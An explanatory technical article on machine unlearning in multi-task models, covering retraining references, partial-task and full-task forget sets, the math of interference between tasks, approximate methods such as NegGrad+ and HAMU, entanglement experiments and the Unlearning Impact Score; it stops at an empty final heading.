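# Unlearning in Multi-Task Models Without Damaging Other Tasks

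## What unlearning means in a model with several tasks

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data, or a chosen ability, from a trained model. Early work was motivated by privacy law, under which a person may ask a company to erase data about them after the company has already trained a model on it. The purposes have since widened to include removing copyrighted text, poisoned data, bias and dangerous knowledge.

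Most unlearning methods still assume that a model does a single job, as Huang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning* (2026). Many models in use do several jobs with the same parameters. For example, a car's vision network finds vehicles and lane markings in one pass, and a language model writes code and answers medical questions. Changing the shared parameters to remove one thing can change how well the model does everything else.

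### Losses, gradient steps and shared parameters

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. To train it, engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output on an example lies from the right answer (the label). The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. A gradient step moves every parameter a little way against its slope:

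θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the parameters, L is the loss and η is the step size. Repeating this step on fresh batches of examples lowers the loss. Reversing its sign gives gradient ascent, which raises the loss. The simplest unlearning methods apply gradient ascent to the data they are meant to remove.

In the most common multi-task design, all tasks share one stack of layers, the backbone, which turns an input into features. Each task also has its own small head, which turns those features into that task's answer. Training minimises a weighted sum of the task losses, λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … , where the weights λ set how much each task counts. Only a task's own loss affects the parameters of its head, but every task's loss affects the parameters of the backbone, so their final values are a compromise among the tasks.

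Engineers accept the compromise because a shared network needs fewer parameters and because training on related tasks together can improve performance. Wang, Pourpanah and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a driving system that detects objects, marks the drivable area and marks lane lines. One network with a shared backbone needs 4.43 million parameters and performs better overall than three separate networks, which need 9.68 million in total.

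Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so engineers often freeze the weights and train a small addition instead, usually a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to the output of a frozen weight matrix W, so a layer that computed Wx now computes Wx + BAx. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, the adapter has 16,000 trainable numbers, compared with a million in W. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* (2021) reported a 10,000-fold cut in trainable parameters. B usually starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. After training, the engineer can add BA into W, and the finished model runs no slower than the original. An unlearning update can also take the form of an adapter. In Huang and colleagues' experiments,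 all the tasks share a single adapter, just as they share the backbone.

### Retraining as the standard

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. In *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), the French data protection authority, CNIL, applies that right to trained models as well as datasets, unless the model counts as anonymous. Li, Zhou and colleagues note in *Machine Unlearning* (2024) that deleting a record from a database has little effect on the model, because the patterns learned from the record stay in the weights. An engineer can't look up the weights that belong to one person, because training spreads each example's contribution across the network. CNIL accepts that, in general, nobody can yet trace that contribution.

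Retraining avoids the problem of tracing the influence of the forget set, the data to be unlearned. The engineer trains a new model from scratch on only the retain set, which is the rest of the training data, so nothing in the new model can come from the forget set. This model is the retrained reference. Engineers judge other methods by how closely their results match it.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, build their definition of unlearning on that comparison. Training involves chance, in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the same data can yield many different models. The definition therefore compares probability distributions over models. Exact unlearning produces the same distribution as retraining on the retain set. Approximate unlearning allows a gap no larger than some tolerance, on a stated measure of distance that may look at the weights or only at behaviour.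 One widely used version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what anyone can infer about a single record. It requires, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are close to zero, no test on the finished model can reliably tell which of the two procedures produced it.

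A model that matches the retrained reference will often still do well on the forgotten data. Huang and colleagues trained a vision model on photographs of rooms, then retrained it without a tenth of them. The original model's outlines of objects in the removed photographs scored 0.93 for overlap with the true outlines, where 1 is perfect. The retrained model scored 0.76 on the same photographs, about the same as its score on new ones (0.75). By this standard, a model has forgotten photographs when it performs about as well on them as on new ones, and a method that drove the score to zero would go too far. The retrained model also left little evidence of which photographs had been in the original training data. Membership inference is an attack that guesses from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data. It scored 0.97 against the original model's outlines and 0.55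 against the retrained model's, where 0.5 is chance.

There are reasonable doubts about using a retrained model as the standard. It may still answer a question about deleted material if the same facts appear elsewhere in the retain set, which will look like failure to whoever requested the deletion. It may also make up an answer because it has lost the evidence for the right one. Yoon and colleagues grant both points but reply that unlearning concerns the influence of particular data, and that a company that wants a model to say nothing about a subject wants something other than unlearning. Their reply is sound as far as it goes, but it means that a developer can carry out a person's deletion request perfectly and the model may still produce information about that person.

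Cost is the larger obstacle. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. The original training pipeline, or the record of where the data came from, may also no longer be available. Under the GDPR, a company has one month to respond to a request, and two more if the case is complex. CNIL asks companies to consider retraining whenever the burden is not disproportionate, and lets them batch requests into a periodic retraining. CNIL's later *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* describes "unprecedented difficulties" with rights over the model itself and allows disproportionate cost to be taken into account. Where retraining would be disproportionate, companies must filter the model's outputs or take similar measures, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes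 recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. Filters leave the weights unchanged, so they are not unlearning by the definition above. Approximate methods are meant as a middle option between full retraining and filtering, and researchers usually test them on models small enough to retrain for comparison.

### Four parts of the training data

A deletion request for a single-task model specifies which training examples to forget, and the rest are kept. When a model has several tasks, the request must also specify which tasks it applies to. Huang and colleagues therefore treat each training item as a triple of an input, a task and the input's label for that task, so a photograph with labels for three tasks counts as three items.

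An unlearning request that selects some inputs and some tasks divides the items into four parts. The forget set holds the selected inputs' labels for the selected tasks. The other three parts make up the retain set: the selected inputs' labels for the other tasks, the other inputs' labels for the selected tasks, and the other inputs' labels for the other tasks.

Suppose a model learns three tasks from 10 photographs of people: identifying faces, recognizing actions such as running or cooking, and estimating depth, which is the distance of each point from the camera. Each photograph has one label per task, so there are 30 labels in total. Two of the photographs show a woman who objects to their use.

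If she wants the two photographs out of the model altogether, she is asking for full-task unlearning, which removes an example's labels for every task. The forget set then has 2 × 3 = 6 items. Every task is now a chosen task, so the two parts for "other tasks" are empty, and the remaining 8 × 3 = 24 items are all in the part for other photographs on the chosen tasks.

She might object only to the system recognising her face. Huang and colleagues describe this case, in which an image is withdrawn from identification for privacy but kept for action recognition. In a similar example, a shop stops using a customer's activity for recommendations but keeps using it for fraud detection. They call this partial-task unlearning, the removal of an example's labels for only some tasks. The forget set shrinks to 2 items, the identification labels on her photographs. Her photographs keep their 4 labels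 for action and depth, and the other eight photographs keep their 8 identification labels. The remaining 8 × 2 = 16 labels involve neither her photographs nor identification.

Another kind of request removes a whole task for everyone. For example, the operator may decide that the model should not identify faces at all. The operator then removes all 10 identification labels and keeps the 20 labels for action and depth. Huang and colleagues mention this kind of removal only in a footnote and do not test it. Elsewhere, "unlearning" ordinarily means removing a whole task. LessWrong, a discussion forum with many writers on AI safety, defines machine unlearning in terms of "unlearned" and "retained" tasks.

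| Request | Forget set | Same photographs, other tasks | Other photographs, target task(s) | Other photographs, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-task: 2 photographs, all 3 tasks | 6 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Partial-task: 2 photographs, identification only | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Whole-task: all 10 photographs, identification only | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The empty cells matter because unlearning can only do damage where there is something to preserve. After a full-task request, no label on the woman's photographs needs protecting, and the risk is to the other eight. A partial-task request is more delicate because the backbone computes one set of features from each photograph and passes it to all three heads. An update that spoils those features for identification is likely to spoil them for action and depth as well. Whole-task removal leaves no identification labels to protect, so all of the risk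 is to the other tasks.

The retrained reference also depends on the request. For the full-task request, it is a model trained on eight photographs. For the partial-task request, it is a model trained on all ten with two labels missing, so the woman's pictures still help shape the backbone through their action and depth labels. Someone who wants a photograph to have no influence on the model has to request full-task unlearning.

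For whole-task removal, the reference is a model that was never trained on identification. Deleting the identification head doesn't produce such a model, because the backbone keeps whatever identification training put into it. Huang and colleagues raise the same objection to giving each task its own adapter and deleting one on request, and add that separate adapters require a lot of resources as the number of tasks grows.

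### When the tasks are skills

Language models use the same output layer for every subject, with no separate heads for reasoning, coding or chemistry, and most of their training data is plain text without task labels. A page on how enzymes work may teach a model some biology, chemistry and English grammar at once. The page has no biology or chemistry labels, so nobody can remove one and keep the other. The four-way split still makes sense as an idea, but someone has to define its parts.

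In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) divided English Wikipedia into text to forget and text to retain, for language models trained on it. They sorted the articles with an automatic topic classifier and used those on biology, about 3.7% of the training text, as the forget set. Articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment formed an "adjacent" group, close enough to biology to be at special risk, and all other articles became the retain set. This division did not fully separate biology from the other topics. A training method designed to separate biology from everything else inside the network also pushed the adjacent articles somewhat away from the retain set, though it had treated those two groups alike. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that the adjacent articles contain biology that the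 classifier did not label.

Other requests are to remove a capability rather than the influence of specific documents. A developer who wants a model to forget how to help with bomb-making must decide whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of general chemistry, and the training data does not determine the answer. Yoon and colleagues consider this a policy question. They would reserve "unlearning" for cases with a precisely specified forget set and use terms such as "suppression" for the rest. The distinction is useful, though common usage ignores it. When a paper reports that a model has unlearned a skill, the evidence is often a drop in test scores, without a retrained model for comparison.

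It is also harder to define what unlearning should preserve when the forget set helped the model learn a general skill. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trained a model on another developer's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and now has to remove them. If those traces made the model better at mathematics in general, a model retrained without them would be worse at it, and true unlearning would have to cause the same loss. A method that kept the full ability would have kept part of what it was supposed to remove. Similarly, identification labels in a vision model may have improved action recognition through the shared backbone. Huang and colleagues nonetheless use the original model as the target for what should be kept, and the retrained model only for what should be removed. The choice makes little difference for their room photographs, where the original and retrained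 models score 0.93 and 0.94 for object outlines on the retained images. It could matter a great deal when the forget set is the main source of a skill.

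## How removing data for one task damages the others

Suppose the operator of the three-task model removes the identification labels on the woman's two photographs. The model's depth estimates for those photographs may get worse too. Huang and colleagues call this task-level interference, meaning damage to other tasks on the examples the model is supposed to forget. The model may also get worse at identifying people in the other eight photographs. They call this instance-level interference, meaning damage to the target task on examples the operator wants to keep, and one formula covers both kinds.

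### What exact retraining changes

The formula comes from comparing the original model's parameters, θₒ, with those of the retrained reference, θᵣ. Let R be the average loss on the retain set, F the average loss on the forget set, and ρ the size of the forget set divided by the size of the retain set. For the woman's partial-task request, ρ is 2/28, or about 0.07.

Training on all the data minimises R + ρF, so the gradients of the two parts cancel out at the original model:

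∇R(θₒ) + ρ∇F(θₒ) = 0

Retraining minimises R alone, so ∇R(θᵣ) = 0. The next step uses curvature, the rate at which a gradient changes as the parameters move. For a model with many parameters, curvature is a matrix, the Hessian. Call the Hessian of the retain loss H. When the forget set is small, the two models lie close together, and the retain gradient changes between them by roughly the curvature times the distance:

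∇R(θₒ) ≈ H(θₒ − θᵣ)

The forget gradient hardly changes over such a short distance, so one vector, g, can stand for it at both models. Substituting both into the first equation gives H(θₒ − θᵣ) + ρg ≈ 0. Solving for the movement that retraining causes gives

θᵣ − θₒ ≈ ρH⁻¹g

The inverse, H⁻¹, makes the movement long in directions where the retain loss is flat and short in directions where it is steep. Finally, the change in a single retained item's loss, ℓ, is roughly the item's own gradient times the movement:

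ℓ(θᵣ) − ℓ(θₒ) ≈ ρ ∇ℓᵀH⁻¹g

This is Huang and colleagues' Theorem 1. The terms it leaves out are of order ρ², which is tiny when ρ is small.

The item's loss rises if its gradient resembles the forget gradient after adjusting for curvature, because the forgotten labels had been helping the model fit that item. The loss falls if the gradients oppose each other, and it would not change if the two tasks shared no parameters. The sum of these changes over the depth and action labels on the woman's photographs is the task-level interference, and the sum over the identification labels on the other photographs is the instance-level interference.

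These first-order changes sum to zero over the whole retain set because the retained items' gradients cancel at θᵣ. Retraining moves some loss from one retained item to another, but it can't raise the average loss, because that is what it minimises.

The theorem assumes that H is invertible and that training reached a minimum. Large networks rarely meet either condition exactly, since their parameters can usually move in many directions without changing the loss. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining what interference depends on than for predicting its size in a particular network.

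### Why approximate methods do more damage

In practice, exact retraining does very little harm to what the model should keep. Huang and colleagues removed all three tasks' labels for a tenth of their room photographs, which makes ρ about 0.11. The table gives scores on the photographs they kept. The outline score is the same overlap measure as before. The depth score is the share of points where the estimated depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the truth, and the surface score is the share where the estimated surface direction is within 30 degrees of the truth.

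| Model | Object outlines | Depth | Surface direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Retrained | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| SSD | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Influence | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Fisher | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.41 |

The last four rows show approximate methods. NegGrad+ raises the loss on the forget set while continuing to train on retained data. SSD shrinks the parameters that matter most to the forget set. Influence and Fisher use curvature-related estimates. All four methods had the same photographs to remove as the retrained model but did far more damage.

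One reason is that an approximate method has to choose its own direction. The obvious choice is to follow g, along which the forget loss rises fastest. Huang and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows that this is usually wasteful. Consider a step δ that starts at the retrained model and must raise the forget loss by a fixed amount γ, so that gᵀδ = γ. The retain gradient is zero there, so the step raises the retain loss only through curvature, by ½δᵀHδ. The cheapest step that meets the requirement is

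δ = γH⁻¹g / (gᵀH⁻¹g)

Retraining moves the model in this direction. Following g works equally well only when multiplying g by H doesn't change its direction, for example when the retain loss rises equally steeply in every direction.

An example with two parameters shows the difference. Suppose the retain loss curves ten times as sharply along the first parameter as the second, so H is diagonal with entries 10 and 1. The forget gradient is (1, 1), and the forget loss has to rise by 1.

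- **Following the forget gradient:** the step is (0.5, 0.5). It raises the retain loss by ½(10 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.5²) = 1.375, and more than 90% of that comes from the first parameter.
- **Taking the best step:** H⁻¹g is (0.1, 1), which scales to a step of about (0.091, 0.909). It raises the retain loss by ½(10 × 0.091² + 1 × 0.909²) = 0.455.

Both steps achieve the same amount of forgetting, but the first does three times as much damage to the other tasks. The gap widens as the curvature becomes more uneven. If the first parameter's curvature were 1,000 instead of 10, the damage would be about 125 from following the forget gradient and 0.5 from the best step.

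The length of the step also matters, because the damage to the retained data grows with the square of the required rise in forget loss. If the forget set in this example is a tenth the size of the retain set, retraining raises the forget loss by only 0.11 and slightly lowers the retain loss. A method that aims for a rise of 1 takes a step about nine times as long, and would damage the retained data even if it used the exact curvature.

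Methods that take account of curvature don't always do well. Influence and Fisher both try to, and they are among the worst in the table. The full Hessian of an adapter with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so practical methods must estimate it roughly. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) describes the local approximations behind such methods as computationally demanding or fragile at modern scale. The comparison shows that approximate updates cause most of the damage, but it doesn't isolate the reason, because the methods in the table also differ in many ways besides their use of curvature.

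The case for using curvature is strongest in linear regression, where the model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs and Zhao and colleagues can calculate everything exactly. They add a penalty on large weights, which guarantees that H has an inverse. A single Newton step, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse curvature, produces exactly the retrained model. Gradient ascent on the forget set alone doesn't use the retain set's curvature and generally produces a different model.

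GradDiff, a common method that minimises R − αF, can cause damage that grows quickly as α, the weight on forgetting, increases. When the forget set is a single example, the gap between the unlearned model's outputs and the retrained model's is proportional to α/(1 − αk), where k measures how distinctive the forgotten example is compared with the retained data. If k is 0.5, raising α from 1 to 1.8 makes the gap nine times as large. At α = 2 the formula breaks down because the loss no longer has a minimum. Engineers can compute k from the original model, so they could in principle identify risky requests before changing the model.

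### Which retained examples suffer most

In Zhao and colleagues' analysis, a retained example's output changes in proportion to its "cross-leverage" with the forgotten examples, which is their similarity after adjustment for curvature. A retained example with no cross-leverage is unaffected, however much the unlearning method overshoots.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, studied gradient ascent on one deleted example in linear regression. They found that the loss on each retained example exceeds its loss under retraining by an amount that grows with the square of its overlap with the deleted example. A retained example with an overlap of 0.8 therefore has 16 times the excess loss of one with an overlap of 0.2. They found a similar pattern in a network trained on handwritten digits. After they made it forget the digit 9, accuracy fell furthest, relative to retraining,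 on the digits whose internal representations were closest to those of 9. This happened with both gradient ascent and random labels, a method that trains the model on wrong answers for the forget set. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) likewise identifies retained samples that correlate strongly with the forget set as the most vulnerable.

An average can hide this damage. If a method barely affects performance on 95% of the retained data but ruins it on the 5% closest to the forget set, the overall score will still be high. Continuing to train on the retain set may not solve the problem. For unlearning with random labels in an idealised classifier, Dolgova and Stich prove that training on the full retain set can make the model agree with a retrained one on every retained training example. The two may still disagree on new inputs that resemble the forgotten ones.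 Dolgova and Stich attribute this to the random labels, which continue to shift the model's predictions on such inputs away from those of a retrained model. They replace the random labels with predictions from a small model trained only on retained examples near the forget set. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this brought the unlearned model substantially closer to a retrained one.

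These results come from single-task models. In a multi-task model, the label closest to the woman's identification label is the depth label on the same photograph, since both heads work from the same features. But the two heads may use those features differently, in which case their gradients may not overlap much.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, whether unlearning did more damage to the other task or to the same task on retained photographs depended on the tasks. When NegGrad+ removed only the outline labels from a tenth of the room photographs, the depth score on those photographs fell from 0.86 to 0.83. The outline score on the retained photographs fell further, from 0.93 to 0.81. A second model learned to classify photographs and to locate the objects in them. When NegGrad+ removed some of its classification labels, the location score on the same photographs fell from 0.54 to 0.42.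 The classification score on the retained photographs fell less, from 1.00 to 0.92.

### When forgetting has to cost something

Proposition 1 describes a step from the retrained model, where the retain gradient is zero. A model partway through unlearning is at a different point, where the retain gradient may help or hinder. In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) ask how much a single small step from the model's current parameters must damage the other tasks.

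They answer with the dot product of the retain gradient, r, and the forget gradient, g:

κ = r · g

When κ is positive, a step that raises the forget loss also tends to raise the retain loss, which is called gradient conflict. When κ is negative, a single step can raise the forget loss and lower the retain loss.

Chen and colleagues require each step to raise the forget loss by at least q and to be no longer than s. They then look for the step that does best by the retain loss. When κ is at or below −q‖r‖/s, where ‖r‖ is the length of r, the best step goes straight down the retain gradient, and the forget loss rises by enough as a by-product. Otherwise, the best step has two parts. One goes up the forget gradient, just far enough to meet the requirement. The other uses the rest of the permitted length to go down r⊥, the part of the retain gradient at right angles to g. The retain loss then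 changes by

κq/‖g‖² − ‖r⊥‖√(s² − q²/‖g‖²)

The first term is the harm that forgetting does to performance on the retained data, and the second is what the step recovers by improving that performance in ways that don't affect the forget loss. For gradients of fixed length, the smallest possible harm never falls as κ rises, so Chen and colleagues use κ to measure how hard an unlearning request is.

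For example, suppose both gradients and the longest permitted step have length 1, and q is 0.5, half of what a full step up the forget gradient would achieve. Then κ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients.

| Angle between gradients | κ | Best possible change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| 120° or more | −0.5 or less | −1.00 |
| 90° | 0 | −0.87 |
| 60° | 0.5 | −0.50 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0 |
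| 0° | 1 | +0.50 |

Forgetting need not damage performance on the retained data until the angle falls below 30 degrees. The value of κ is positive well before that, but a step can make up for the conflict between gradients by moving in other directions. Below 30 degrees, too little of the retain gradient is left for this, and to a first approximation, every step that forgets enough also damages performance on the retained data.

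Chen and colleagues also derive a version that includes the curvature of the retain loss and does not limit the step length. When the retain gradient is zero, the smallest increase in retain loss under this version is q²/(2gᵀH⁻¹g). For the two-parameter example, this is 0.455, the same as for the best step under Proposition 1.

The theorem's first equation also implies that unlearning should start easily. At a fully trained model, the retain gradient is −ρg, directly opposite to the forget gradient, so the first small step can help both forgetting and retention. This alignment disappears as the model approaches the retrained reference. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, κ did rise as unlearning went on. They suggest that fewer directions remained that could improve both.

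Their method, hardness-aware multi-objective unlearning (HAMU), repeats the calculation at every step. It draws a batch from each set, computes the two gradients and κ, and uses the formula to choose the kind of step. It stops when κ shows that damage is unavoidable. One version, HAMU-Q, fixes how much the forget loss must rise and protects the retain loss as far as possible. The other, HAMU-U, fixes how much the retain loss must fall and forgets as much as possible. Both apply the rule to each layer separately and set higher targets for layers with larger gradients. In their tests, this worked better than a single rule for the whole network.

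Chen and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The forget set ranged from one entire class to a random mixture of all ten. Estimated κ rose with the share of the forget set drawn at random, with a correlation of about 0.99. When the forget set was a whole class, both GradDiff and HAMU raised the forget loss and lowered the retain loss. With three-quarters of the forget set drawn at random, only HAMU made appreciable progress on either aim without hurting the other. When the forget set was entirely random, HAMU-Q, run without its stopping rule to see what would happen, hurt performance on the retained data too.

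Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern, with average κ about 50% higher when the retain set contained paraphrases of the text to forget. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) also reports that the gradients are only weakly coupled when a model forgets a whole class, but strongly coupled when it forgets a random tenth of its data, or facts about invented people in TOFU, a standard test for language models. Deletion requests under privacy law are more likely to resemble the harder cases, since the people who make them are unlikely to all belong to one category.

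HAMU's guarantees hold only while a linear approximation of the loss is accurate. In the language model, HAMU-U slightly worsened performance on the retained data, which it was supposed to improve, until Chen and colleagues reduced the step size. The guarantees also concern the loss, which is an imperfect guide to behaviour. Zhao and colleagues tuned several methods to reach the same forget loss as a retrained digit classifier, and the resulting models still gave very different outputs. In addition, κ uses the average gradient of the whole retain set. In a multi-task model, the forget gradient could conflict with depth estimation but agree with action recognition, and the average would hide the conflict. Chen and colleagues did not test a model with several tasks.

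### Conflict in particular directions

A single number for the whole network, or even for one layer, can also hide conflict between forgetting and retaining, because the two may require compatible changes to most of a layer's weights but conflicting changes to a few. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for these conflicts within each layer.

They describe forgetting with a loss that the method lowers, so conflicting gradients point in opposite directions, whereas in Chen and colleagues' notation they point the same way. Suppose the forgetting loss has a gradient of 1.0 for a single weight and the retain loss has a gradient of −0.9. Their sum is 0.1, so an ordinary update would move the weight slightly, lowering the forgetting loss but raising the retain loss. The sum is small because two large gradients nearly cancel. It would also be small for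 a weight that neither loss depends on, but leaving that weight unchanged does no harm.

A layer's weights form a matrix, and Bai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to patterns of change across the whole matrix. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the combined gradient into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value, σ. If the forgetting and retain gradients have strengths a and b in one of these directions, and φ is the angle between them, then

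σ² = a² + b² + 2ab cos φ

Suppose the strengths are 1 and 0.9. If the gradients nearly agree, with a cosine of 0.98, the singular value σ is about 1.9. If they nearly oppose each other, with a cosine of −0.98, σ is about 0.2. A small singular value therefore warns of conflict without requiring the two gradients to be computed separately. Spectral Saliency Unlearning keeps only the strongest patterns in each layer's gradient (70% of them by default in the CIFAR-10 tests). Engineers can add it to most existing gradient-based methods.

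The warning isn't perfect. If the two gradients are equally strong, the small update that remains still lowers both losses, however sharply they disagree. If the forgetting gradient is ten times as strong as an opposing retain gradient, the singular value will be large and the method may keep a direction that harms the retained data. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict overall performance, and that measuring the conflict directly might work better but would take more computation.

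The results are good overall but only partly support the explanation that the technique works by protecting retained data. The technique was added to SalUn, an earlier method that updates only selected weights, and the result was compared on four scores with a model retrained without the forgotten data. When an image classifier had to forget half of CIFAR-10, the average gap from the retrained model shrank from 3.9 to 3.2 points. But accuracy on the retained images, which should have improved if the explanation were right, fell from 97.4% to 94.9%, further from the retrained model's 100%. The improvement came from scores on the forgotten images.

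The evidence from image generators fits the theory better. After a generator forgot one class of CIFAR-10 images, its pictures of the other classes had an FID (lower is better) of about 15 to 16 when the technique was added to SalUn, compared with 20 to 21 for SalUn alone. On TOFU, adding the technique to the strongest method for making a model forget without a set replacement answer improved Llama-2-7B's retained performance in two of three tests and reduced it in the third.

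### A controlled test of entanglement

All these calculations suggest that forgetting is harder when the data to forget and the data to keep use the same structure inside the network. Researchers call this sharing entanglement. Most studies of it vary the forget set or the unlearning method, as Chen and colleagues did with their mixtures of classes. These studies leave open whether the network's structure matters in itself, because changing the forget set also changes the task.

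Wybitul and colleagues kept the data and the methods the same and changed the model. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on Wikipedia, divided into biology, adjacent subjects and everything else. To vary the entanglement, they used selective gradient masking, a training method that directs what a model learns from chosen text into a small reserved group of parameters. They chose the biology text and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each block of the network.

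The first model had ordinary training throughout. The others used masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training. Wybitul and colleagues then measured how far apart biology articles and retained articles lay in each model's final layer. Models with more masking showed less entanglement on all three measures, with the biggest change between the 40% and 60% models.

They applied three unlearning methods to every model, without telling the methods which parameters had been reserved for biology:

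- **Weighted gradient ascent** raises the loss on biology text, concentrating on words the model predicts confidently, while training on retained text.
- **Weight divergence regularization** trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values. It uses no biology text.
- **RMU** pushes the model's internal response to biology text in random directions and holds its response to retained text steady.

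The models started with different losses, so the researchers measured each one's change from its own starting point. They ran each method with several settings and five random seeds, and compared the models once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. By then, the retain loss had risen about four times as much in the most entangled model as in the least entangled ones under both weighted gradient ascent and RMU, and about 1.3 times as much under weight divergence regularization.

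These three results differ in strength. Under weighted gradient ascent, the models fell into two clear groups, and the 60%, 80% and 100% models did much better than the rest. Under weight divergence regularization, the differences were small and the error ranges overlapped. Entanglement may have mattered less there because this method never follows a gradient from the biology text. RMU did very little damage, so its fourfold difference is between two small numbers. The 20% model also broke the pattern under RMU, doing about as well as the least entangled models.

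The adjacent subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, were a harder test because none of the methods included training to protect them. Weighted gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage in the most entangled model as in the least entangled ones. Under weight divergence regularization, the models ranked in the same order by damage, though the error ranges overlapped. Under RMU, there was no clear order.

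The experiment is the most direct evidence so far that a network's internal structure affects how much damage unlearning does. Wybitul and colleagues caution that they could not change entanglement alone, because a different training procedure may change other properties of a model. For example, masking is meant to concentrate a subject in a few parameters, which might make it easier to remove whether or not its representations overlap with others. The experiment can't separate the effect of this concentration from that of reduced entanglement. It also covers only one subject in small models, and all of its tasks are kinds of text, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for a vision model with several heads.

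## How preserved performance is measured

Overall accuracy can hide both kinds of interference, so a multi-task test has to score each part of the data separately. In the woman's partial-task request, the operator removes the identification labels on her two photographs and keeps everything else. A complete test would check five things:

- how well the model still identifies her in those two photographs
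- how well it identifies people in the other eight, which reveals instance-level interference
- how well it estimates depth and recognises actions in her two photographs, which reveals task-level interference
- how well it does all three tasks on photographs it has never seen
- whether an attacker can tell that her identification labels were once in the training data

Testing on unseen photographs matters because a model can memorise the retained training examples and still score well on them while getting worse at the task in general.

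For the attack, Huang and colleagues use only the model's loss, which is usually lower on examples from the training data. The attack's score is the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten photograph has a lower loss than a randomly chosen new one. Random guessing would score 0.5, but that isn't always the right target for an unlearned model. The attack scored 0.45 on the depth estimates of their retrained model, which had never seen the forgotten photographs, presumably because those photographs happened to be slightly harder than the new ones. Comparing an unlearned model with the retrained one accounts for such differences in difficulty.

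### The Unlearning Impact Score

Huang and colleagues combine these checks into one number, the Unlearning Impact Score (UIS). Each task has four scores: performance on retained, forgotten and new photographs, and the membership attack's score. The deviation for task t adds up how far each of the four lies from a reference model's score, as a fraction of the reference:

dₜ = |s₁ − r₁|/r₁ + |s₂ − r₂|/r₂ + |s₃ − r₃|/r₃ + |s₄ − r₄|/r₄

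Here s₁ to s₄ are the unlearned model's scores and r₁ to r₄ are the reference scores. The UIS is the average of dₜ over all tasks, so lower is better. In a partial-task request, the reference is the retrained model for the target task and the original model for every other task.

Take their own method on the room photographs, after it removed only the outline labels from a tenth of them. Its outline scores were 0.8602 on retained photographs, 0.7517 on forgotten ones and 0.7073 on new ones, and the attack scored 0.5545. The retrained model's were 0.9400, 0.7636, 0.7515 and 0.5499. The outline task therefore contributes

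0.0798/0.9400 + 0.0119/0.7636 + 0.0442/0.7515 + 0.0046/0.5499 ≈ 0.168

or 16.8%. The same calculation for all three tasks gives:

| Task | Retained | Forgotten | New | Membership | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object outlines (target) | 8.5% | 1.6% | 5.9% | 0.8% | 16.8% |
| Depth | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| Surface direction | 5.9% | 6.3% | 8.0% | 6.1% | 26.3% |

The three totals average 15.4%, which is the published UIS. Each total adds four deviations, so the scores are off by about 4% on average. More than half of the UIS comes from surface direction, a task that unlearning was not supposed to affect.

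### Which model to compare with

Using the original model as the reference for kept tasks is a simplification. Even exact retraining slightly changes performance on those tasks, as Theorem 1 implies, so a perfectly retrained model would not get a UIS of zero on a partial-task request. The change grows with the size of the forget set, so the original model is a less reliable guide to what retraining would preserve in the largest requests Huang and colleagues test, which cover half of the photographs.

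The reference for the target task is also approximate. Huang and colleagues report scores for only one retrained model. It did much worse on the removed photographs at all three tasks, so it evidently trained without any labels for those photographs. The correct reference for a partial-task request would have kept their depth and surface labels. Those labels might have helped it draw outlines in them too, in which case the published target slightly overstates how much the model should forget.

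For full-task requests, Huang and colleagues name the original model as the reference for retained and new photographs in their main text, but use the retrained model throughout in their appendix. The published figure for their method, 22.0%, matches the appendix, whereas the rule in the main text would give 22.2%.

The membership part of the score is also weak because Huang and colleagues use the same measurement to choose the model and to grade it. They stop unlearning when the attack's score is closest to the retrained model's. A developer without a retrained model can't choose a stopping point this way.

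### What one number hides

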